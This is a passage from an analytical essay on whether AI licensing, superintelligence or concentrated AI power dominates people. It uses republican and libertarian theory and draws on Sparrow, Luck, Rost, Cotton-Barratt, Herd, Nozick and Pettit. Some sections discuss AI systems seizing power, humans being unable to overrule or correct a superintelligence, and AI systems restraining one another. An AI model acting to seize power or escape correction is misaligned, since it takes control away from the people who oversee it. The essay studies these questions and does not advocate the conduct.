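An AI system might have unchecked power over people, or some people might have unchecked power over everyone else because they control AI. With licensing agencies and dominant AI projects, the concern is mostly about the people in control, but philosophers have developed the argument about AI systems more fully.

### Would a friendly AI be a master?

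Some people in the AI industry take the idea of a kindly AI ruler seriously. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, calls it "an AI benevolent dictator". The post cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested very tentatively that AI systems with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources among people.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that life under an AI that ruled us would be a disaster however kind it was. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if computers ever got control, "we would survive at their sufferance", and that with luck they might keep us as pets. Many people respond to this worry by looking for ways to keep AI friendly. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet, even if it has the run of the house.

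His argument assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, is a real prospect. Such an AI could interfere in people's choices, and people could not stop it. By Pettit's definition, it would therefore dominate them, whatever its goals.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might leave people free. It might interfere only for their own good, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and his subjects would still be unfree. It might instead ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow finds some merit in this idea, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens and lose its power if it fails to convince them. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would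 listen to people only for as long as it chose to.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". He answers that the AI would still dominate people if it could harm them if it wanted to, and that people would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would count as an agent if they did.

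Torvald's goodwill did not make Nora free, because he could change his mind. That reason does not apply to an AI of this design, which could not change its mind. A stricter republican would say that people would still have no control over the AI and would be relying on its designers to have understood their interests correctly. Sparrow himself worries that an AI with a fixed idea of our interests might come to disagree with us about them.

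He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all, and he compares AI development to work on chemical weapons, which international law prohibits. (A ban on AI research would need an enforcer, who might also be a master.) But he does not hold the absolute claim, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet, if the benefits were spectacular.

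### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist, because it would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Luck largely accepts premise 2, since Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. To test premise 3, Luck replaces the AI with the God described by the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free and therefore perfectly good. This God could intervene in the world but might never do so.

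Sparrow's reasons seem to apply equally to God. God's goodness gives people no control over God. God might consult them before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they disliked the decision. They also could not look God in the eye as equals. If Sparrow is right, we should not want God to exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, including nonbelievers.

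The comparison also helps answer whether an AI that could not want to harm us would be an agent. On this conception, God cannot want anything immoral, and most people still think of God as an agent. You probably cannot want to torture a child for fun, and you are an agent too. Luck seems right about this, though the point does not show that anybody could build such an AI.

A republican can reply to the argument about God in two ways. The first is to accept that people would be unfree under an all-powerful God, and perhaps to be glad that no such God exists. The second is that nobody put God in charge, whereas a company that builds a superintelligence chooses a master for everybody else. You can object to that choice even if you would welcome God's rule.

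Luck's own solution is to revise premise 1, based on a story about two futures. In both, humanity grows decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decides to attack alien civilizations before they become a threat. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the AI dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

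Luck finds support for this in how we treat children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. She thinks parents should try to raise them in the least dominating way. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children.

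The story about the aliens is weaker than it looks, because humanity was about to do something far worse to them than the AI does to humanity. A republican who counts the aliens' freedom could prefer the second future on republican grounds. Luck also draws too strong a conclusion from the story, which is that if a friendly AI turned out to be bad, the lost freedom would not be what made it bad, provided the AI was the right kind of agent. But losing freedom can still be bad even when the loss is worth bearing.

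Luck does not deny that a friendly AI would dominate us and make us less free, and is not confident that an actual AI would interfere only when it should. Since Sparrow allows for exceptions, the two disagree mainly about how much the lost freedom matters. Evidence that an AI had excellent judgment should make Luck more willing to live under it, but Sparrow could accept that evidence and still object that it gave nobody any control over the AI.

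### Can people put limits on a superior intelligence?

Sparrow and Luck both imagine an AI that nobody can restrain, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, starts with a superintelligent AI that has legal limits. Its job might be only to watch for existential risks or to verify that countries obey a treaty, and existing governments would keep all their other powers. People could suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and would have to reauthorize it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

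He tests this arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. He finds built-in failures on four of the six. Better design might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but he thinks legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory.

On non-domination, he draws a comparison with the European Commission, an unelected body with a good deal of power over the EU's member states. National governments, the European Parliament and the courts can all check it, though critics say they do so too weakly. To the extent that these checks work, it is because the people doing the checking can understand what the Commission is doing. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence might be of very little use if nobody could tell when to use it, or if the AI could get around it. Republicans usually respond to domination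 by reforming the institution, but no such reform would close the gap in ability that causes the domination here.

This may be too pessimistic, because people can switch off machines they don't understand. Rost treats the problem of keeping a superintelligent AI open to correction as unsolved rather than insoluble. If engineers solved it, people would have a real but crude check, since an off switch does little to help someone who wants to challenge a single decision and keep the AI running.

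Rost also suggests that several AI systems might check one another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales raises the similar possibility that a group of AI systems might set up institutions to limit what any of them could do to humans. He thinks it fairly clear that, without such limits, AI systems that had seized enough power could dominate us. His paper is about whether they would actually do so, and he takes no position on Sparrow's view that the mere ability matters. For a republican, AI systems that restrain one another would help only if they could not all agree to stop doing so.

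Other philosophers doubt that an algorithm can be a master at all. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in a 2022 paper, discussed in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), that algorithms have no will of their own and that government by algorithm could reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion. They add that citizens would need equal influence over whoever runs the algorithm, or it might just transmit its makers' will. If they are right, any domination would come from whoever controls the AI.

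### The One Ring

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, worries about a single project that builds highly capable AI first and gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He compares such a project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner the power to rule everyone. He published the essay on September 13, 2024, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk.

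Cotton-Barratt thinks there would be something wrong with making the ring even if its maker had not been evil. A project that gains enough power to take over the world disempowers everyone else "no matter its intentions". They might be happy with what it does later, but they would still live at its mercy, and he compares them to slaves with a benevolent master. In a footnote he thanks a reviewer for noticing the similarity to Pettit's work and says he took the slave analogy from Pettit.

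He contrasts this with legitimate ways of gaining influence, such as persuading people or selling them things they want. He thinks a large international coalition would be better than one company or country, but might still be somewhat illegitimate without the agreement of citizens and, ideally, their oversight. A republican would require that oversight, because people who agree to a ruler they can never remove are still subject to unchecked power.

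The post also makes several arguments that depend on results. A project without competitors would have less need to satisfy anyone and would have reasons to hold on to its power. Its leaders might get worse, because powerful people hear less criticism and suffer less when they behave badly. Evidence could weaken any of these arguments, for example by showing that leaders with secure power stay decent, but it would not affect the complaint about living at somebody's mercy.

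Cotton-Barratt says his essay is deliberately one-sided, and that a single project may be inevitable or even the best option available, partly because rival projects may find it harder to agree on safety standards. He would trust the decision more if the people making it recognized that what they were doing was "a kind of evil". He thinks the wrong doesn't depend on how the power is used, but he rejects the absolute claim described earlier.

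### The case for one ruler

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, defends something close to what Cotton-Barratt fears. Herd would rather nobody built artificial superintelligence (ASI) until we understand it better. But if people do build it, and it obeys whoever controls it, he thinks one ruler might be safer than many rivals.

Herd's reasoning is mostly psychological. Past rulers feared that rivals would kill them, depended on flatterers for information, and exploited people because they needed their labor or land. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and well informed, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost. Herd thinks that most people wish others more good than harm, and that such a ruler would probably become a better person over decades or centuries of reflection. He puts the chance of a good or very good result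 at 90–99%, though he stresses how unsure he is. A reader replied that Herd was in effect saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried".

The reader and Herd are arguing about what a ruler would do. A republican could accept nearly everything Herd predicts.

| Claim in the essay | What follows if a republican grants it |
|---|---|
| Secure power would make most rulers kinder. | People have a kinder master. |
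| Fear, greed and bad information caused most past tyranny, and a loyal superintelligence would remove them. | Abuse is less likely, but nobody can prevent it. |
| One person's rule would probably turn out well. | There is a reason to accept the loss of freedom, but it is still a loss. |
| If many people had superintelligent AI, some would use it to build terrible new weapons. | The alternative also threatens people with domination, so one ruler may not be the worst option. |
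| A small group would be better if the public directed it. | The group might not dominate anyone, if the public could enforce its directions. |

The first three claims leave the verdict alone. The last two could change it, and neither depends on the ruler's character.

Herd writes that how such a ruler treated people would "be wholly the result of their [the ruler's] preferences". He finds this reassuring because he expects the preferences to be kind, but a republican could use the same words to explain what is wrong with the arrangement. Herd jokes that we might all have to celebrate "Samday" every week for a thousand years. That would be a mild form of tyranny, but the ruler alone would decide whether to impose it, and could impose something worse.

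He also says that the ruler would hear plenty of criticism and would probably ask the superintelligence whether the critics had a point. A kind ruler can pass this half of Sparrow's test by listening to reasons, but nothing would happen if the ruler ignored them.

### AI that people already use

Academic work on existing AI is mainly about the power of companies. Hamilton looks at advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window so that targeted advertisements won't reveal the surprise to his partner. Hamilton compares him to a slave who adapts to his master's moods. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and the comparison is strained because a spoiled surprise hardly threatens a basic liberty.

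His political examples are stronger. X, the social media company, agreed to censor some posts in Turkey shortly before an important election. OpenAI blocked Victor Miller from using ChatGPT after he built a chatbot to run for mayor. Blocking the chatbot may have been reasonable, but a company was deciding who could be a candidate. Deleting your accounts gives you little protection from this power, since you still have to live under the politicians your neighbors elect.

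Hamilton notes that recent research has eased some fears that social media algorithms push people toward extremism, but he thinks the companies' power compromises freedom anyway. The research weakens his objection only if it found what it did because companies couldn't radicalize their users even if they tried, since they would then have less power than he supposes. If they could but choose not to, a republican has as much to object to as before. So studies of a technology's effects can matter to a republican when they show what its owners are able to do with it.

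Maas (2025) argues more broadly in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective. Since every citizen has these liberties, Maas infers that all citizens of digital societies are dominated. This inference seems hasty, because everyone may have the same liberties without depending on AI to the same degree to exercise them.

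In that paper, Maas describes the power relation as one between the AI and the person subject to it. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, treats developers as the dominators instead. This fits Pettit's theory better, because Pettit thinks a dominator must be an agent, such as a person or a company, and not a mere system. Maas traces developers' power in fields such as health care to who makes decisions, the systems' technical limitations, and wider social structures. Maas proposes that developers deliberately "design for non-domination".

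In an earlier paper on machine learning, Maas says that domination is wrong because it is an obstacle to a good life. An objection on that basis depends more on results than Sparrow's does. If people flourished for decades under unaccountable AI, it would be harder to argue that the AI was an obstacle to their flourishing.

Maas traces the problem of domination to an "innovation-friendly" approach to AI. Hamilton wants users to have more control over algorithms and a way to challenge algorithmic decisions, and international institutions to oversee companies that operate across borders. Neither uses non-domination as a reason to leave AI companies alone. By their reasoning, an AI licensing agency could make people freer by checking the power of companies.

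### How far do these arguments reach?

None of these writers develops a republican objection to government licensing of frontier models. Hamilton supports public regulation in general, and Maas's *Innovation and Domination* discusses the dispute over how best to regulate AI. Sparrow would halt the research rather than license it.

Writers outside academic republicanism have addressed control of compute more directly. Herd argues that if powerful AI were widely available, preventing disaster would require someone to monitor all computing and manufacturing equipment. The monitor would then have the concentrated power that wide availability was supposed to avoid. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, describes a scenario in which the United States and China commandeer the entire AI supply chain so that all future AI serves their goals. This might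 protect the world from dangerous AI, the post suggests, but the rest of humanity would be "subjected to the whims" of two governments. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could raise the same worry because the two countries have a leading role in it, although a treaty can bind its members to rules, unlike the takeover described in the post.

Sparrow's argument is harder to extend to governments and agencies because it assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, whereas voters can replace a government and a legislature can abolish an agency. Rost's argument is also hard to extend, because officials at a licensing agency are about as clever as the people who oversee them. That makes the agency more like the European Commission than his superintelligence. His harsher conclusions would apply if the officials came to rely on AI whose judgments nobody could assess, or if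 a compute treaty used a superintelligent AI to verify compliance.

Cotton-Barratt comes closest to discussing government licensing when he imagines one project that trains the best models and licenses other companies to adapt and sell them. These would be commercial licenses, and customers would have many companies to choose from. He would still worry, because the project could decide which companies got access. A government agency that could refuse licenses at will would have similar power over AI companies. A republican would still have to show how that gave the agency power over everyone else to complete the objection.

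## How does the republican objection differ from the libertarian one?

Suppose the founders of a small company want to train a powerful AI model that would harm nobody. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, they would need an agency's permission and could go to prison for going ahead without it. Libertarians object to the threat of prison whoever controls the agency, while republicans want to know who controls it.

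### Coercing the harmless

Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that people have rights that no other person or group may violate. These are mainly rights against force, theft and fraud. He thought a state could use force to protect them, but not to pursue other goals, however popular. His view suggests this argument against AI licensing:

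1. It is wrong to threaten people with force unless they are violating somebody's rights or are about to.
2. A license requirement threatens force against everyone who trains a powerful model without permission, including people whose models would violate nobody's rights.
3. So a license requirement wrongs those people.

This argument applies however accountable the agency is. Voters might elect its director and a court might hear appeals within a week, but the founders would still face prison for doing something harmless. The objection would stand even if everyone else in the country had voted for the law, because Nozick thought a majority had no right to do to you what its members had no right to do individually.

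Risk is a problem for the first premise. If a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he will probably harm nobody, but other people may surely stop him. Nozick accepted that people may forbid some actions because they are too dangerous, but he thought they sometimes owe compensation for doing so. His example was an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Nearly everybody drives, and being unable to is a serious disadvantage, so the people who gain safety should compensate the epileptic. The principle he suggested would not require compensation for the man with the revolver, or for a manufacturer with an unusual and dangerous process. Training a frontier model seems more like the unusual process than like driving, so Nozick might let a government stop a sufficiently risky training run without compensating the developer.

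Evidence can affect the libertarian objection too, but only if it is about the developer. If a certain kind of training run had a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people, a libertarian could agree to stop it, even if the officials who stopped it answered to nobody. A republican might also accept a loss of freedom to avoid that danger, but would still need to know what else those officials could do.

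Licensing is a blunt way to deal with risk because it makes every developer apply so that officials can find the few dangerous projects. Libertarians would prefer a law that forbids specific dangerous acts and leaves other developers alone.

### Permission to publish

People made the same complaint about book licensing. In 1643 Parliament required English printers to get approval before publishing, and John Milton attacked the system a year later in *Areopagitica*. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone wrote that freedom of the press meant no "previous restraints" on publication, though courts could still punish authors afterwards. American courts now presume that such "prior restraints" are unconstitutional.

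There are good reasons to prefer punishment after publication to licensing before it. A prosecutor has to prove a case in open court, while a licensor can suppress a book by not acting on the application. Licensors also have an incentive to be too strict, because the public will blame them for a harmful book they approved but will never see a good one they blocked. Officials overseeing AI would have the same incentive.

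But the threat of punishment is little use against a harm that nobody could repair. If a developer released a model that helped somebody start a pandemic, suing the developer would not bring back the dead, and nobody could recall the copies of the model. In 1979 a federal judge made an exception even to the freedom of the press by stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case only after other publications had revealed much the same information.

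The argument from prior restraint is also partly republican. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both Milton and Blackstone among the classical republicans, and Blackstone complained that licensing made one man "the arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points". An independent court that could overrule the licensor would partly answer that complaint, but it would not satisfy an author who objects to asking permission at all.

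### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to put something like the libertarian objection into law, starting with Montana in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American courts. The act covers permits and tests as well as bans, so a state AI license would have to meet this standard. It also defines computational resources so broadly that a data center gets the same protection as a laptop.

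The act lists four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or reducing nuisances caused by data centers.

The list is not exhaustive. Preventing mass deaths would presumably qualify, though the state would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The act does not override federal law, so it would not protect anyone in Montana from the Sanders–Casar agency.

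Other states have been slower. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject in January 2026 (LegiScan, *Relating to the right to compute*, 2025). It passed an ordinary bill in March, but the Senate sent that bill for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). An Idaho bill that treated computation as protected speech stalled in committee (Lee and Castro, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, 2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would go further than Montana's law by expressly protecting AI development and deployment. A committee has approved it, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*). South Carolina and Virginia have also considered bills. These bills appear to follow a model from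 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group (Route Fifty, *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds*, 2026).

Laws of this kind are libertarian rather than republican in two respects. They restrain only governments, so a company that rents out computing power could cut off a customer in Montana for criticizing the company, and the customer would have no complaint under the act. They also apply the same test to an agency whether or not it is accountable.

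They are less absolute than Nozick's theory, however. Jake Morabito of ALEC told New Hampshire legislators that their bill would shift the burden of proof from the citizen to the government and make agencies focus on "tangible, proven threats" (*Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*). He also denied that it would be a blank check for harmful conduct. A government with enough evidence could therefore restrict AI. This will satisfy people who think officials regulate without enough evidence, but it is hard to prove a threat from a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

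Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes these bills, told Route Fifty that "your right ends when someone else's right begins". Libertarians believe that too. But she added that the right to compute ends wherever the government has legitimate reasons to regulate access to AI, a standard that would allow far more regulation. A republican could accept that standard if the public had enough control over what counted as a legitimate reason.

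### Can a law leave people as free as before?

Republicans think a law need not reduce anyone's freedom if the people subject to it share control of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Pettit's in which Andrea hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it back that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her, but he is not her master because he is carrying out her instructions. Pettit thinks a state can relate to its citizens in roughly this way.

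An obvious difference is that Andrea agreed to the arrangement, while the founders may have voted against licensing and lost. Pettit accepts that citizens will disagree about what the state should do, so he does not claim that each of them commands every law. He proposes a "tough-luck test". Suppose the state decides to build a prison near your house. If you and your fellow citizens share equally in a good enough system of control over the state, you have reason to think the decision was bad luck rather than a sign that officials were hostile or indifferent to you, because the system would have produced it anyway. By the same test, founders whose model failed a published safety standard would have reason to think they had been unlucky, unless the agency had approved an identical model from the director's friend.

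Nozick told a story that challenges this reply. You begin as the slave of a brutal master. He becomes kinder, then demands only three days' work a week, then lets you take a job in the city and send him three-sevenths of your wages. Later he lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what all of you must do. Finally they let you vote too. Nozick asked when you stopped being a slave, and he meant readers to notice that the last stage resembles a democracy.

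Pettit can answer that you are still a slave at the last stage, because the other voters can do whatever they like to you and your one vote will hardly ever change the result. He says that, besides letting people vote, a state must let them challenge its decisions in court and in public, and that it must not have "discriminatory power", the power to deal with an individual as it likes without treating similar cases alike. With these protections added to the story, it would no longer be clear that you had a master.

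That answers the charge of slavery, but Nozick could still point out that you have to hand over three-sevenths of your wages. Similarly, a fair licensing law might leave the founders with no master but still stop them from doing what they wanted. In his early work, Pettit said that such a law, like a lack of money, "conditions" their freedom without "compromising" it. Anyone who values non-interference for its own sake will still count this as a loss, and republicans who share that value should too. They can consistently say that the founders have lost something even though nobody dominates them.

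### Hayek's position

The economist Friedrich Hayek is often grouped with libertarians, but his definition of freedom sounds republican. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he called it "independence of the arbitrary will of another". He wrote that a courtier who lives in luxury but must do whatever his prince orders may be much less free than a poor peasant. He also thought that people are not obeying another person's will when they follow general rules that lawmakers set in advance without knowing whom the rules will affect.

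Hayek could therefore accept some licenses. He saw no objection in principle to restricting the sale of poisons to qualified people, as long as anyone who met the conditions had a right to permission that a court would enforce. An official who could decide for himself which AI counted as "advanced" would have worried him much more.

Hayek differed from Pettit over democracy. He pointed out that foreigners living in the United States cannot vote there, but did not think this made them less free as individuals. In his view, if the rules were general and the courts enforced them, people's freedom did not depend on having any control over the rules. For Pettit, a foreign government that wrote an AI licensing law and applied it with perfect consistency could still dominate the people who had to obey it.

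### Four cases

| Case | Libertarian verdict | Republican verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A strict license, with fixed rules and a right of appeal | Wrong, because it coerces developers who have harmed nobody | Need not dominate anyone, if the public controls the law |
| A minister who may shut down any AI service or project, but never does or threatens to | He has coerced nobody so far | People whose basic liberties depend on AI are already less free |
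| A private company that decides who may use the best models | Within its rights, if it built them without force or fraud | Dominates people who depend on those models for their basic liberties |
| No regulation of AI beyond ordinary law | Best, as long as courts deal with force and fraud | Depends on who has power over whom; may leave people at a company's mercy |

The minister's case is harder for libertarians than the table suggests. Most would want to repeal his power at once because they would expect him or his successor to use it, but a long record of restraint would weaken that expectation. They could also object that the minister claims a right to command that nobody has. But if that claim wrongs people even when he commands nothing, libertarians are objecting to power as well as its use, which brings them much closer to the republicans.

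In the case of the private company, the libertarian has to explain why power does not matter. Nozick did limit ownership, since he thought the owner of the only water hole in a desert could not charge whatever he liked. But he said a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it except on her own terms, because sick people are no worse off than if she had never invented it. An AI model is more like the drug. The comparison becomes less convincing if schools and employers come to rely on the model and the alternatives disappear, because the company could then leave people worse off than they were before the model existed.

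In a similar example from Hayek, people settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but then every spring except one dries up, and the owner of the last spring can coerce them. Hayek thought the best remedy was probably to require such a monopolist to treat all customers alike. The same rule would stop an AI company from cutting off a newspaper that criticized it.

### Which uses of AI are basic liberties?

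Libertarians object to any coercion of harmless people, whether it stops them from building a data center or from writing a letter. Republicans care a good deal about whether the choice at stake is a basic liberty, meaning one that is important to a flourishing life and that everyone can exercise at once without spoiling it. At least four choices involving AI might qualify.

Training a frontier model fails the test for a basic liberty almost by definition, because if everyone trained such a model, hardly any of them would be at the frontier. The expense alone would not disqualify it, since few people can afford to start a newspaper and freedom of the press is still a basic liberty. A developer could similarly argue that training a model is a kind of scientific inquiry, which everyone may pursue. That is a fair point about ordinary experiments, but a general liberty protects a particular activity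 only if the activity is compatible with other people's basic liberties, and training a model that gave its owner control over everyone else would not be.

**Owning chips.** Pettit's list of basic liberties includes owning property, and everybody can own a computer at the same time. But that doesn't imply a freedom to own any number of chips, just as the freedom to travel doesn't let people ignore traffic rules. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted sets the limit at 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, which is far more than most people would ever want at home. A power to confiscate any computer on suspicion would be different, because it would cover the computers people use to write and organize.

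Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model. Publishing weights resembles speech, and many people can do it at once. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program, though the appeals court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Weights are harder to treat as speech than source code is, because people can read and discuss code, while they publish weights mostly so that others can run the model. Pettit's account would protect the publication of most small models, but not of one that let any user shut down a hospital.

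**Using AI** has the best claim of the four, because one person's use rarely prevents anyone else's, and people who depend on AI to write and learn need it to exercise liberties they already have. The liberty probably does not extend to using the very best model if others would do nearly as well.

If this is right, a large developer has a weaker republican complaint than the public does. An agency that refuses the developer a license takes away a chance to make money and do interesting research, but the developer's staff can still speak, publish most of their work, change jobs and use the AI that everyone else uses. The developer may still have a strong libertarian complaint, since the agency threatens to punish it for something that might be harmless. Members of the public would never train a frontier model, so they have little to fear from the refusal itself. They have much more to fear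 from whoever ends up controlling the AI they depend on, which could be the agency or the developer. A license that limited the developer's power over its users could make the public freer overall.

The developer's complaint becomes stronger if the agency can refuse licenses for any reason. An official could then hint to a company that its next application will go more smoothly if its chief scientist stops criticizing the government. Training a frontier model is not one of the scientist's basic liberties, but speaking is, and the agency's power over the model now gives it power over what she says. A small developer would be more vulnerable than a large one because it could not afford to wait for a new government or move abroad.

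## Is non-domination a goal to promote or a limit that may not be crossed?

Suppose a new AI agency would have some unchecked power over everybody, but would also break the much greater power that one company has over some people. A republican has a reason to oppose the agency and a reason to support it. To choose, they have to decide whether the goal is to minimize domination or whether nobody may impose it, even to prevent more of it.

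### Two kinds of pacifist

Philosophers describe this as a choice between promoting a value and honoring it. Promoting honesty means doing whatever leads to the most honesty overall, which might include telling a lie, while honoring it means being honest yourself.

Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, gives the example of two kinds of pacifist. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War. The Quakers refused to take part in violence, while Russell wanted there to be less of it. They disagreed about the Second World War because Russell came to think that fighting Hitler was the lesser evil.

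A republican like Russell would treat non-domination as a goal and accept some unchecked power if it reduced the total. A republican like the Quakers would treat it as a side-constraint, a limit that no one may cross even to reduce domination overall.

### Why Pettit chose the goal

In *Republicanism*, Pettit held that the state should promote non-domination, so it may accept some domination in one place to prevent more elsewhere. One of his reasons, McBride (2015) reports in *Freedom as non-domination*, is that only a theory of this kind is realistic enough for governments to act on. This reason has some force. A state that could never allow any unchecked power could hardly run a police force, because rules cannot cover every case and nobody can check every use of the discretion that officials are left with.

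Pettit also argued that the state could not promote non-domination very far by favoring a few people. How well you can resist interference depends on how powerful you are compared with the people around you, so making the strong stronger leaves everyone else more exposed. He expected that a state trying to reduce domination would usually have to make people more equal.

His 2000 paper makes a more abstract argument. Suppose a government believes that no government should have unchecked power over AI, but it could force three others to give up such power by seizing it for itself. If it is right for any government to refrain, there seems to be a reason to want each of them to refrain. If this government seizes power, three of the four will refrain instead of only one. It would therefore need a reason to care more about its own conduct than about everyone else's.

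Pettit thinks that defenders of constraints can escape his argument only by treating "right" like "prudent". You can agree that it is prudent for a stranger to save for retirement without having any reason of your own to want it. Similarly, they would have to say that the rightness of an act gives only the person acting a reason to want it done. He considers this a serious drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one. It doesn't seem very serious to me if the alternative is to wrong one group of people whenever that would stop others from wronging a slightly larger group.

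### Nozick's mob

Nozick had the same kind of trade in mind when he criticized what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", the view that we should minimize the total amount of rights violation, giving more weight to worse violations. He imagined a mob rampaging through part of a town, killing people and burning houses. If the authorities could calm the mob by punishing an innocent person, a utilitarian of rights would have to approve, because violating one person's rights would protect the rights of many others.

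Nozick recognized that it might look irrational to refuse to violate one person's rights when doing so would mean fewer violations overall. He answered that people are separate individuals, each with only one life, and that no larger social being gains when one of them suffers for the sake of others.

A defender of the goal view has a good reply to the case of the mob. In their 1990 book *Not Just Deserts*, John Braithwaite and Pettit argued that officials willing to frame an innocent person would threaten everyone's freedom, since anyone could be next. In republican terms, the power to frame one person at will is usually a power to frame anyone. A utilitarian who counted only happiness might approve of framing somebody in secret, but secrecy would not remove the domination, because people can be dominated without knowing it.

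This reply works because the power would threaten everyone, so it fails when a policy would put one group at somebody's mercy and make everyone else safer. A government might give an AI company complete control over the workers in one region if the company gives up its power over the rest of the country. The total amount of domination could fall a great deal, but Nozick's complaint on behalf of the workers would be just as strong.

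### Forst's right to justification

Nozick's limits mostly protect people from force and fraud. The philosopher Rainer Forst (2013), in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination*, bases a limit on domination itself. His principle is that nobody should be subject to rules or arrangements that others cannot properly justify to them as a free and equal person. Everyone affected must be able to share the reasons, and nobody may claim a privilege they deny to others.

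Forst also insists that everyone has a right to be "an active agent of justification" for the basic arrangements of their society. If experts designed an AI agency that reduced domination but imposed it without asking anybody, Forst would say that they had wronged the people they were protecting.

Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, thinks that he and Forst mostly agree. Pettit regards respect as a good that people can give one another only by maintaining it across many situations, including inconvenient ones. A state that promoted such respect would act much like a state that honored it. But Forst calls the right to justification categorical, and finds it hard to "imagine a value that could trump that right and status". Pettit accepts that something could. He thinks we might override respect, whether it is a good or a right, if killing someone were the only way to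 save millions of lives.

That doesn't settle the dispute, because someone could make an exception for catastrophes and still reject smaller trades. They might accept an unchecked agency to save millions of lives, but not to reduce the total amount of domination by a fifth.

### A worked example

A country of 100 million adults has to choose between licensing AI and leaving the market open. We can score each person's domination from 0 (nobody has unchecked power over that person's basic liberties) to 10 (slavery). All the numbers here are invented.

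Under the license, an authority could withdraw any AI service from anyone without giving a reason. Most people could still speak and work without the service, though less easily, so each of them scores 2. The authority would also stop any company from gaining a hold over its customers. The total is 200 million.

Forecasters expect that in the open market, 20 million people will end up depending on one company for their jobs and most of their contact with other people. The company could cut any of them off at will, so each scores 8. The other 80 million can easily switch providers and score 0. The total is 160 million, so someone who wants to minimize domination should choose the open market.

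The answer changes if the estimates do.

| Estimates | Total under the license | Total in the open market | Which has less domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 million | 160 million | Open market |
| The company would gain power over 30 million people | 200 million | 240 million | License |
| A court could overturn some of the authority's decisions, so everyone under the license scores 1 | 100 million | 160 million | License |
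| The company would gain power over 30 million people, but the authority could also read everyone's messages, so everyone under the license scores 3 | 300 million | 240 million | Open market |

With the original scores, the two policies are equally bad if the company gains power over 25 million people. The forecast of 20 million could also be an average. If the company had a one-in-four chance of gaining power over 80 million people and would otherwise dominate no one, the expected total would still be 160 million.

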